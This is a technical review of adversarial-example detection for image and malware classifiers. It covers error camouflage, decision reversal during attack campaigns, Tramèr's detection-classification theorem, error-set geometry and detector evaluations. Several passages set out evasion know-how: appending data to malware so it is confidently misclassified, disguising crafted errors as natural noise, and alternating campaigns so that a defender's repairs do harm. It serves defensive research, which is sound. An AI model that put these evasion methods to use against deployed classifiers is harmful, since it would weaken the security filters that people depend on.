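An error detector can use the difference in spread. The distributions of scores among turbid and clear inputs are

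$$p(s \mid \text{turbid}) = \frac{1}{20} \cdot \frac{1}{0.0693} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{|s|}}, \qquad p(s \mid \text{clear}) = \frac{1}{20} \cdot \frac{1}{0.9307} \cdot \frac{e^{|s|}}{1+e^{|s|}}$$

Echauz and colleagues set the detector for an environment in which half of all inputs are turbid. It then flags any score at which the turbid curve is higher than the clear one. The curves cross where

$$e^{|s|} = \frac{0.9307}{0.0693} \approx 13.43, \qquad |s| = 2.597$$

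and the detector flags everything between −2.597 and 2.597.

Ranking inputs by their distance from zero separates turbid from clear inputs with an AUROC of about 0.91. The model also lets us quantify the complaint about test design. Suppose crafted errors have the same distribution of scores as natural ones, so that no detector using the score can tell the two apart. In a typical test, which compares crafted errors with ordinary inputs, the same ranking would still detect attacks with an AUROC of about 0.88.

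### Reversing the flagged decisions

With only two classes, a defender who is sure that a label is wrong knows the right one. Echauz and colleagues therefore considered a system that reverses every decision the detector flags. In normal use, the detector flags 2,597 of the 10,000 inputs. The classifier was wrong on 621 of these, so reversing them all corrects 621 errors and creates 1,976 new ones. Accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.79, a harm the paper calls "ROC inversion".

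The detector catches 90% of the errors but still does badly here, because clear inputs outnumber turbid ones by more than thirteen to one. Reversing a group of decisions raises accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong. In this model, the chance of an error doesn't exceed 50% at any score, so reversal wouldn't raise accuracy in normal use at any cutoff.

During an attack the calculation changes. Echauz and colleagues describe a campaign in which crafted errors raise the turbid share to 50%, with benign and malicious inputs equally common. If the defender does nothing, the classifier is right half of the time, no better than a coin toss. The reversal rule now corrects 90% of the turbid inputs and spoils only 21% of the clear ones, and accuracy rises to 84.2%:

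| Environment | Turbid inputs | Accuracy without reversal | Accuracy with reversal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal use | 6.9% | 93.1% | 79.5% |
| Campaign | 50% | 50.0% | 84.2% |

A campaign can also affect only one class of file. In another of the paper's examples, benign files behave normally but 62.5% of the malicious ones are turbid. The filter still blocks 6.9% of benign files but now catches only 37.5% of the malware. On the ROC curve, a campaign pulls the point for the usual threshold down towards or onto the diagonal for random guessing. The researchers call this a "pinch-down".

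The reversal rule pays off only in a large campaign. With the cutoff at 2.597, the turbid share has to exceed about 19% before reversal does more good than harm. Since 6.9% of ordinary inputs are turbid already, crafted errors would have to make up about 13% of all traffic. A defender who knows the turbid share $\pi$ can do better by reversing decisions only where

$$|s| < \ln\left(13.43 \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

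At the natural share of 6.9%, the right-hand side is zero and nothing changes. If an attacker adds five errors to every thousand inputs, the defender should reverse decisions within 0.07 of zero, which prevents about one error per 8,000 inputs. This defence therefore barely hinders a patient attacker who stays within the normal variation in errors.

Echauz and colleagues conclude that protecting a classifier against single adversarial inputs is "a misguided design goal". Their calculation supports a narrower conclusion, because a defender can respond to a flag without reversing the decision. If staff in the example reviewed the 2,597 flagged inputs and labelled them correctly, the error rate among the remaining automatic decisions would fall from 6.9% to 1.0%. Reviewing a quarter of all inputs is too much work for most malware filters, but it could be reasonable for a classifier that reads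 medical scans. Reversal is even less useful when there are more than two classes, because learning that a digit is not a "3" leaves nine other possibilities.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, grouped errors similarly but chose to reject them rather than reverse them. They argued that a safety monitor for a neural network should detect the network's errors. Many researchers had instead judged monitors by whether they rejected unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, a monitor scores worse for passing an unusual picture that the network gets right, and better for passing a familiar-looking one that the network gets wrong. They tested on 27 sets of unusual images, including unknown objects, blurred or brightened pictures and three standard attacks.

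Echauz's group makes a more general argument against detecting single errors, which is that if a detector could accurately recognise them, developers would already have used it to improve the classifier. This is convincing when the detector and the classifier use the same information, as they do in the one-score model, but a detector may have more information. For example, the detector in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* checks whether the label stays the same when the image is flipped or slightly shifted, which a single pass through the classifier does not show.

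### Tests on digits and malware

For their first experiment, Echauz and colleagues turned the digit network from Dhaliwal and Shintre's study into a two-class classifier that separates "1" from every other digit. The original network was more than 99% accurate. The new classifier's score was half the difference between the logit for "1" and the highest of the other nine logits. They sampled 2,400 ordinary images and used a standard attack by Carlini and Wagner to make 2,400 false positives and 2,400 false negatives.

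As the model predicts, the crafted errors' scores clustered around the threshold. Reversing decisions for scores between −1.6 and 1.6 made the classifier worse on ordinary images. The change looked small on the ROC curve, but the false-positive rate rose almost tenfold, which would matter a great deal in practice. In a simulated campaign where half of the inputs were turbid, the ROC curve fell as predicted, and reversing decisions in the right range of scores recovered much of the loss.

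These results are weak evidence about whether crafted errors resemble natural ones. The network made only two natural errors on the 2,400 ordinary images, both false positives, so the researchers used crafted errors instead, even when choosing which decisions to reverse in normal use. The attack would also be expected to concentrate scores near the threshold, because it searches for the smallest change that produces an error, and such a change usually moves the score only just across the threshold.

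The second experiment used a classifier that made many natural errors. It was an unreleased Symantec model for a device that scans USB drives in industrial plants, and it was trained on the raw bytes of half a million program files. The researchers deliberately made it less accurate so that the effects would be easier to see. On 2,000 clean and 2,000 malicious files collected in the month after training, it made 357 false positives and 498 false negatives, an error rate of about 21%.

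The attack appended data to files until the model was more than 97% confident in the wrong label. This produced 512 false positives and 524 false negatives. With the natural errors included, 37.5% of the inputs were turbid, and the classifier's ROC curve fell to roughly the level of random guessing. A repair fitted to the new scores brought the curve most of the way back to a usable level, though it stayed below the original.

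The crafted errors in this experiment did not resemble natural ones even in their scores. None scored between −4 and 4, the region around the threshold of 2.2 where the one-score model would put most natural errors. Echauz and colleagues report that crafted errors dominated one extreme of the scores for clean files and the opposite extreme for malicious files. A high-confidence attack of this kind resembles correct classifications, which also tend to have extreme scores, and would pass a detector that flags uncertain decisions. The experiment is good evidence that a campaign can ruin a classifier and that a defender can partly repair it, but it is evidence against the idea that all errors form a single group with a common distribution of scores.

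Even if natural and crafted errors matched perfectly in score, other features of the input might still separate them, because the score reduces a file of up to 700,000 bytes to one number. In the malware test, a detector that read the files could have looked for unusual blocks of data at the end, which the score does not record. The one-score model cannot show whether such features exist, because it assumes that crafted errors follow the natural distribution. Echauz and colleagues extended their model to inputs with many dimensions and to imperfect classifiers, and reported the same overall results, but the decision still depended on a single score.

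A different measurement gives some support to the one-class view. *AdvCheck* (2023) examined the local gradient, which is how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in an input. It found that 500 misclassified training images had gradients similar to those of adversarial inputs, and so did 500 misclassified images with simulated weather. Only the training images are natural errors in the strict sense, because a program that searches for a network's mistakes generated the weather images. Another feature might still separate natural errors from adversarial inputs, and direct comparisons of the two have found measurable differences.

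### Repairing a classifier during a campaign

The proposed repair leaves the classifier itself unchanged and reinterprets its scores. The defender collects recent inputs whose true labels have become known and plots the scores of the benign and malicious ones separately. Smoothing turns each plot into a curve, $p_0(s)$ for benign inputs and $p_1(s)$ for malicious ones. The repaired probability that an input is malicious, if both classes are equally common, is

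$$P(\text{malicious} \mid s) = \frac{p_1(s)}{p_0(s) + p_1(s)}$$

In normal use this probability rises with the score and crosses 50% once, but during a campaign it can rise and fall several times. It crossed 50% three times in the digit experiment and four times in the malware experiment, and the repaired classifier switches its label at each crossing. The defender sends the formula to the device, where it runs as a small step after the classifier, and removes it when the campaign ends. To save time, the defender can also use the classifier's own errors to simulate likely campaigns in advance and store a repair for each.

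The repair does not depend on knowing which errors are crafted, so it is useful against well-disguised attacks and may also help when an innocent change in the inputs produces the same pattern. Not knowing the cause becomes a problem when the defender wants to do more than correct labels. A patent on the method, *Machine learning adversarial campaign mitigation on a computing device* (2023), distinguishes "forced" errors from "unforced" ones and notes that a single misread input does not show that an attack is under way. It then describes treating an abnormal number of errors as a sign of an attack, and the response can include quarantining the device. A harmless software update that confused the filter could trigger the same response.

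Echauz and colleagues identify two situations in which the repair cannot work. In one, half of the inputs in each class are turbid, but malicious inputs make up less than 6.9% or more than 93.1% of the total. The best rule then has a single crossing again, so the defender can only move the threshold. This is a serious limitation for malware filters used where malicious files are rare.

The other situation is a campaign that makes the inputs harder without changing what each score means. Suppose the attacker sends the classifier many borderline cases, and a score of 1 still means a 73% chance of being malicious. In the one-score model, this could raise the error rate from 6.9% to about 17%, and reversing the classifier's decisions would only raise it further. Echauz and colleagues thought such a campaign unrealistic, because the attacker would need complete control of the environment. But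 it seems an attacker could get the same effect by submitting many ordinary borderline inputs, without choosing only those that the classifier gets wrong.

The repair's greatest practical weakness is that it needs true labels. Without them, the defender can still watch for an unusual number of scores near the threshold, but the researchers acknowledge that this check would have missed the high-confidence malware campaign. They expected labels to arrive in less than a second for devices connected to a cloud service, and within days for machines that are rarely online. But according to *SEED* (2026), a later malware paper, labels from services that combine many antivirus engines can take weeks or even several months to settle. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) adds that labelling new malware requires either manual analysis by an expert or slow tests in an isolated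 environment, and that neither can keep up with large numbers of files. Outside malware detection, too, production systems rarely receive labels as soon as the inputs arrive, according to *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026).

If the labels arrive after the attacker has stopped, installing the repair lowers accuracy, from 93.1% to 79.5% in the one-score model. The defender then needs another round of labels to learn that the repair should be removed. An attacker who understood this could alternate short campaigns with quiet periods, so that the defender's own repairs cause part of the damage.

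Some newer malware filters avoid the wait by using provisional labels. *ADAPT* (2025) uses a model's own predictions as labels to adapt it to gradual changes in malware, and *LFreeDA* (2025) generates labels from pictures of the files, without manual labelling. The attacked filter's own predictions would help little with the repair, because if it accepts a crafted malicious file as benign, the file's score joins the benign curve and the repaired formula accepts more files like it. Labels from a separate model would help only if the attack did not also fool that model.

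## What theory says about telling attacks from errors

The one-score model is based on the assumption that crafted errors have the same distribution as natural ones. Two lines of theoretical work rely on weaker assumptions. The first compares how hard it is to detect an adversarial input with how hard it is to label it correctly. The second examines the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and where natural and crafted errors lie within it.

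### How a detector yields a classifier

A detector can reject an input without knowing the right answer, so many researchers treated detection as easier than classification. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is unlimited, the option to reject inputs lets a defense withstand changes at most twice as large as it could without that option.

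The proof concerns a system that either labels an input or rejects it. Let $x$ be an unaltered input with true class $y$, and let $d$ be the distance between two inputs. The system is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either answers $y$ or rejects the input. Without the first condition, a system that rejected every input would count as robust.

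From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives a label. On an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the system does not reject, and output the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, guess.

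Suppose that the system is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and that the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to reach $\hat{x}$. If the system gives $\hat{x}$ a label, that label must be $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot come back empty, since $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts $x$. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but this does no harm:

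$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The system accepts $x'$, and it assigns the label $y$ to every input it accepts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The classifier therefore correctly labels every $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. The argument applies to each image separately, so a system that is robust on 75% of images at distance $\varepsilon$ yields a classifier that is robust on at least 75% at $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the system on unaltered images.

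Nobody could use this classifier in practice, because it has to search the whole neighbourhood of an input. Even a small colour photograph has thousands of pixel values, and there is no known way to do this search for a typical neural network.

### The converse, and a parallel with codes

A similar construction works in the other direction, turning a classifier that gives the right label to everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ into a detector. The detector searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of each incoming $\hat{x}$ for an input that the classifier labels differently from $\hat{x}$, and rejects $\hat{x}$ if there is one.

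Suppose that the attacker moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$, to $\hat{x}$, and the detector still accepts $\hat{x}$ with some label. Then the classifier gives that label to every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, including the point halfway between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The halfway point is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is always right, so the label must be $y$. However, the new detector also rejects any unaltered image that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$, so its accuracy on unaltered images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

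Tramèr compares the theorem to a standard result about error-correcting codes: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. For example, if a sender transmits each bit five times, the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. The receiver can detect one to four flipped bits because they always produce an invalid message. If at most two bits flip, the receiver can also recover the original by choosing the nearest valid message, as when 01001 becomes 00000. In the theorem, inputs that the system accepts correspond to valid messages, and the search in step 2 corresponds to finding a valid message nearby.

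### Checking 14 published detectors

The theorem lets researchers compare claims about detectors with the better-tested results for classifiers. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly whatever change the attacker makes within a limit. They measure the size of the change in two main ways, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum distance is the largest change to any single value, usually written in 255ths because image files store 256 levels of brightness.

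Tramèr examined 14 detectors tested on three standard image collections: the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and the larger photographs of ImageNet. Most of the detectors' designers had reported separate error rates, so he combined them into a cautious lower bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \geq 1 - (\text{false alarms} + \text{misses} + \text{classifier's natural errors})$$

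The sum may count an image twice, so the designers' true claims could be stronger. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the three rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, and subtracting their sum from 100% gives 56%.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more accurate under attack than the best that Tramèr could find. These are some of the results, including one of the two exceptions:

| Images | Distance | Detector's limit | Implied accuracy at half the limit | Best classifier at half the limit |
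|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Euclidean | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Maximum | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That fits most of them, but three of the 12 exceeded it by only two to seven percentage points.

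The second row describes a detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019. Its error rates imply that on at least 75% of test images, no change of up to 2.9 could produce a wrong label that the detector accepted. Half that distance is 1.45, or a change of about 0.026 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image if the attacker spreads it evenly. By the theorem, the slow classifier would label at least 7,500 of 10,000 images correctly under any attack of that size, whereas the best classifier available labeled about 3,000 correctly.

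Tramèr thinks the detection claims were more likely to be wrong than to imply an unnoticed breakthrough in classification. He explains that most of the designers had tested only oblivious attackers, while the theorem requires a miss rate against every possible change. Stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. One team did test adaptive attacks on MNIST, with a Euclidean limit of 8.9, and reported a miss rate of at most 5%. But 8.9 is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a "3" with a real "8".

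Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument. The implied classifiers are slow, and nobody has shown that slow classifiers can't be much more robust than fast ones, though there is some evidence that they can't. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made during its training, can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Achieving the same robustness on new images is harder and seems to require more data rather than more computation, and the slow classifier uses no more data than the detector it is built from.

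Certified defences, which are mathematically guaranteed to withstand every change within a set limit, fit the factor of two closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites reached 39% on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% with a limit of 8/255. When both limits doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### Whether the gap remains

Classifiers have improved since then. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a maximum distance of 8/255. Its designers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. Increasing the maximum distance cannot raise a model's robust accuracy, so no listed model exceeds 73.71% at 10/255 or 13/255, where two of the detectors in the table imply 81% and 80%. The gap for those two detectors therefore remains, though it is smaller than in 2022.

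The record is not recent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 and found no CIFAR-10 model published after 2024, though a better result may exist elsewhere.

The evidence is less direct for the worked case because the leaderboard tests Euclidean changes only up to 0.5. At that limit, Bunzel's survey gives an average robust accuracy of 76% for 20 hardened models, about the same as the 2019 detector's results implied at nearly three times the distance. Results for certified classifiers cover somewhat larger changes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reported record results at distances of 0.75 and 1.00, with improvements of 2.7% and 3.8%. Gains this small make it unlikely that any classifier has reached 75% robust accuracy at 1.45.

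Hardening a classifier also makes it less accurate on unaltered images, which gives an attacker more natural errors to imitate. Bunzel compared 96 of the hardened CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found the hardened models 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. The leaderboard's top model makes 632 natural errors on 10,000 test images, while the best ordinary classifier makes 50.

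### Natural errors in Tramèr's theorem

The theorem limits error detectors as well as attack detectors. A perfect error detector would flag every wrong label and no correct one, even when an attacker may change pixels by up to 16/255. If a model with 94% accuracy had such a detector, the theorem implies that the two would yield a classifier with 94% robust accuracy at 8/255, twenty percentage points above the current record.

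But the theorem has no bearing on whether a detector can separate crafted errors from natural ones. An unaltered image counts as a failure whether the system mislabels it or rejects it. Suppose two detectors protect the same classifier, which makes 50 natural errors on 1,000 images. One flags all 50 and the other flags none, but they behave identically on everything else. Their robust accuracies are equal, and so are the guarantees for the classifiers built from them. Yet the detector that flags none of the natural errors could be excellent at telling them from attacks, while the one that flags them all could be useless at it.

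The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who submits an unaltered image that the model is known to misread, or one who sticks a printed patch on an object. The usual measure of a patch is the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

### The distance to the nearest error

The geometric approach treats natural and crafted errors together. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) defined a classifier's error set as all the inputs it mislabels. They asked how close this set comes to an ordinary image, given how often the classifier mislabels that image with random noise added.

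Suppose that the classifier labels an image $x_0$ correctly and that the boundary of the error set is flat, at a distance $D$ from $x_0$. Now add Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part also has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The error rate in noise, $\mu$, is the probability that it exceeds $D$:

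$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. If the error rate $\mu$ is 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is about −2.33, so when $\sigma$ is 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

The number of pixel values, $n$, does not appear in this formula. It does affect the length of the noise as a whole, which is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$:

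| Pixel values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) | 38.8 | 0.23 |

In the largest image, the noise is 167 times as long as the shortest change that causes an error, but it points almost entirely in directions that don't affect the classification. An attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that leads to an error. We should therefore expect a classifier that errs on 1% of noisy images to be vulnerable to tiny adversarial changes, even if its boundary has no strange shape.

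Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the error rate was 1% and used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. For one ImageNet photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189. It also found an error of another class at 0.024, so applying the formula to one wrong label can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

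For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the distance to the nearest error, whatever the shape of the error set. If a model's error rate $\mu$ in Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is less than half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this limit allows. The five models that Ford's group measured were already close to the limit, so the only way to move errors much further from noisy images was to make fewer errors in noise.

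Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. In two-dimensional slices through the space of images, an error from noise and an error from an attack lay in the same connected region. They wrote that, within such a slice, only its closeness to the clean image distinguished the attack's error from the region's other points.

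Even closeness to a correctly labelled picture isn't a reliable sign of an attack. One network in the study by Ford's group labelled 57% of very noisy ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 10% of the published JPEG versions, although the compression was hard to see. The link the group found between attacks and noise also doesn't extend to every kind of natural error. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 model more resistant to attacks and noise, but its accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast was 55%, compared with 86% for the ordinary model.

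### Attacks inside and outside the data

Most natural errors occur on ordinary pictures, which make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) modelled this part as a thin surface, called the data manifold, and measured whether attacks leave it.

They first generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, rotated and resized. Because they knew exactly how the program drew each letter, they could search for the closest image it could have produced. For an attacked letter, the closest image was almost always the original. The attack had therefore moved the image almost straight off the surface, since a sideways movement would have left it closer to another letter. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, using each image's 50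 nearest neighbours to approximate the surface.

Attacks can also stay on the surface. Stutz and colleagues searched through the settings of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. They used a separate generator for each class so that the true class would stay the same. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of an "8" or the collar of a pullover. These inputs were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. On EMNIST, the two kinds differed clearly in their distance from the approximated surface.

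Stutz and colleagues argue that errors on the surface are generalization errors, meaning failures on new inputs of the kind the model was trained for. To support this, they trained models on 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, natural errors became rarer and attacks on the surface succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. The relationship was weaker on pictures of clothing because the generator's images were not close enough to the model's real errors.

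The apparent conflict with Ford's group arises because the two studies compared attacks with different natural errors. Like small-change attacks, photographs covered in random noise are off the surface of ordinary photographs. These attacks can therefore lie in the same region as a model's errors on noisy photographs and still be far from its errors on clean ones.

But an input that lies on the surface may not be a typical natural error. Stutz and colleagues show that such an input could occur naturally, but not that it occurs as often as an attacker would use it. If few natural errors involve an "8" without its tail, an attack that always removes the tail is easier to distinguish from natural errors.

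### Noise that rarely causes errors

Random noise may cause hardly any errors for an attacker to hide among, as Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and attacked its images. For each successful attack, they tried 2,000 random changes of the same length and of two, five and ten times that length. Even at ten times the length, when an aeroplane was hard to make out, most images kept the correct label.

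They explain this with a simple model. Two classes of points fill two balls of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and the centres are $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the balls overlap heavily if $\varepsilon$ is small. A flat boundary halfway between the centres separates the classes. If the points are spread evenly through each ball, then

$$P(\text{natural error}) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\varepsilon^2\right)^{n/2}$$

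and a random change of length up to $\delta$ causes an error with probability

$$P(\text{error after random change}) \leq \left(1-\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\delta}\right)^2\right)^{n/2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 10,000 dimensions, the classifier makes at most two natural errors per million points. Random changes of length up to 0.5 cause errors at most 0.4% of the time. But an attacker who can move each point by 0.1 can cause errors on all but about two points in a million. This is because nearly all points in a high-dimensional ball lie close to any flat cut through its centre, so nearly every point is about 0.05 from the boundary.

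These results are compatible with Ford's formula. On a CIFAR-10 image with a flat boundary, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the shortest successful attack before it causes errors 1% of the time. For noise ten times as long as the attack, the formula predicts fewer than one error in ten million. Both groups describe the same geometry, but Ford's group started from noise strong enough to cause errors, while Sutton and colleagues started from the size of the attack. They disagree more about how much training on noisy images helps. Ford's group found that it moderately improved resistance to attacks, while Sutton's group saw no significant improvement and a large loss of accuracy.

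A classifier of this kind offers little cover for error camouflage, because it makes so few natural errors.

### Sharing a region without looking alike

Attacks and natural errors can share an error region and still be distinguishable, because belonging to the region means only that the classifier mislabels the input. In the ImageNet example, the attacked photograph was 0.189 away from the clean one, while noisy copies were about 31 away. A program that measured graininess could separate the attacked photograph from the noisy copies almost perfectly, without the clean photograph for comparison.

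An attacker can remove this difference by starting from a noisy picture. If the boundary is flat, the part of the noise that points at the boundary is independent of the rest. Natural errors are the noisy pictures in which this part exceeds $D$, which was 0.23 in the earlier example. The attacker takes a noisy picture that the model labels correctly and replaces only this part, drawing the new value at random from the part of the same bell curve above 0.23. The result has exactly the distribution of a natural error in noise. The total variation distance is 0, so no detector that looks at single pictures can do better than chance. The average change is about 0.27, compared with a noise length of 38.8 in the largest image. An attacker could get the same result without using any geometry by adding fresh noise until the model erred, which would take about 100 attempts on average.

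An attack that seeks the smallest change does not do this, because its errors all lie just past 0.23, while natural errors extend further beyond the boundary. A detector with access to the model's score could use that difference even if the pictures looked equally noisy. The perfect disguise also depends on a flat boundary and on a defender who expects noisy pictures, since noise would be suspicious in a collection of clean photographs.

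## Experiments that compare crafted errors with natural ones

Theory does not settle how much crafted errors differ from natural ones in practice. Measuring the difference requires three groups of inputs: those the classifier labels correctly, its natural errors, and crafted errors. Most studies of detectors use only two of these groups.

### Three groups, three comparisons

Comparing each pair of groups tests something different. Suppose two detectors monitor the same classifier. One measures signs that a label is wrong, such as low confidence, and the other measures traces of tampering, such as unusual pixel patterns.

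| Groups compared | AUROC, signs of error | AUROC, traces of tampering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crafted errors and correct predictions | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Natural errors and correct predictions | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Crafted errors and natural errors | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The comparison in the top row is the usual one, but, as Echauz and colleagues objected, it cannot show whether a detector is detecting errors or attacks. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) defines the false-alarm rate as the share of all clean inputs that a detector flags, which groups natural errors with correct predictions. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still tests its detector by comparing normal images with adversarial ones. *Feature-Filter* (2021) added noisy images to check that its detector tolerated natural noise, but it counted only images whose label the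 noise left unchanged, so it excluded natural errors by design.

As in the earlier malware example, a low average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate on natural errors. *VoteAlign* (2026), a detector designed to reduce false alarms, is motivated by a related problem. Under a strict limit on false alarms, a small fraction of high-scoring normal inputs determines the threshold. A detector can do well on average and still fail on those inputs.

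Comparing natural errors with correct predictions belongs to a separate field called failure prediction or misclassification detection. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines the task as rejecting misclassified inputs from the same distribution as the training data, which excludes attacks.

Only the comparison of crafted errors with natural ones tests error camouflage directly. Accurate classifiers make few natural errors, which makes the comparison imprecise. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier makes 50 errors on 10,000 test images, so a measured AUROC of 0.8 would be uncertain by at least about 0.05 in either direction. The two groups also usually start from different images. Researchers tend to attack images that the classifier labels correctly, whereas natural errors happen on images that are hard for it to classify. A detector might therefore separate the groups by the difficulty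 of the image, and an attacker could remove that difference by starting from hard images.

### Adding noisy images to the test

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) added noisy images to the usual test. For each attacked image, they made a copy of the normal image with random noise about as large as the attack's change. Their detector had to flag the attacked images and pass both the normal images and the noisy copies.

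The detector combined two measurements. One is the density of training images around the input, as the network's last hidden layer represents them:

$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} e^{-\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of values in that layer, $X_t$ contains the training images of the class that the network chose, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly an image's contribution shrinks with distance. A low sum means that the input is unlike the training images of that class. The detector also measures uncertainty by running the network 50 times, switching off a random selection of units each time, and recording how much the outputs vary.

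The two measurements, uncertainty and density, catch different attacks. On CIFAR-10, when an attack stopped as soon as the label changed, the network was more uncertain about the attacked image than about its noisy copy in 83% of cases. When the attack continued well past that point, this fell to 4% because the network had become confident in the wrong label, but the attacked image had a lower density than the noisy copy in 99% of cases. Together, the measurements gave an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on a collection of house-number photographs and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. These attacks were made without knowledge of the detector, and Carlini and Wagner later defeated it with attacks adapted to it.

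Most of the noisy copies were not errors, since the networks still correctly labelled 97% of the noisy digits and 79% of the noisy images in each of the other two collections. Even if the test included every image that the networks misread, natural errors made up only about 2% of the inputs the detector should pass on MNIST, 14% on house numbers and 19% on CIFAR-10. The AUROC falls as this share rises, as it would if the detector confused natural errors with attacks, but the collections also differ in other ways. Feinman and colleagues did not report a separate score for the misread images.

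### The flip test

Yuval Bahat, Michal Irani and Gregory Shakhnarovich did score all three groups, in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*. Their detector runs the classifier on an image $x$ and on its mirror image $t(x)$, and measures how far the class probabilities shift:

$$D = \sum_c F_c(x)\,\ln\frac{F_c(x)}{F_c(t(x))}$$

$F_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the original image probabilities of 90% and 10%. If it gives the mirror image 85% and 15%, $D$ is 0.01. If it gives the mirror image 30% and 70%, $D$ is 0.79. The detector flags the original image if $D$ exceeds a threshold.

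On ImageNet, Bahat and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the classifier's five most likely. The flip test separated untargeted attacks by an oblivious attacker from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.966. Zooming in by 5% instead gave 0.964, and adjusting the brightness curve gave 0.941, so the result did not depend on flipping. For natural errors, the AUROC was 0.823, barely better than the 0.806 from the classifier's highest probability alone. A small network that learned from several transformed copies of each image raised it to 0.884. The researchers recommended that network only for natural errors, because an attacker could exploit weaknesses in a learned detector.

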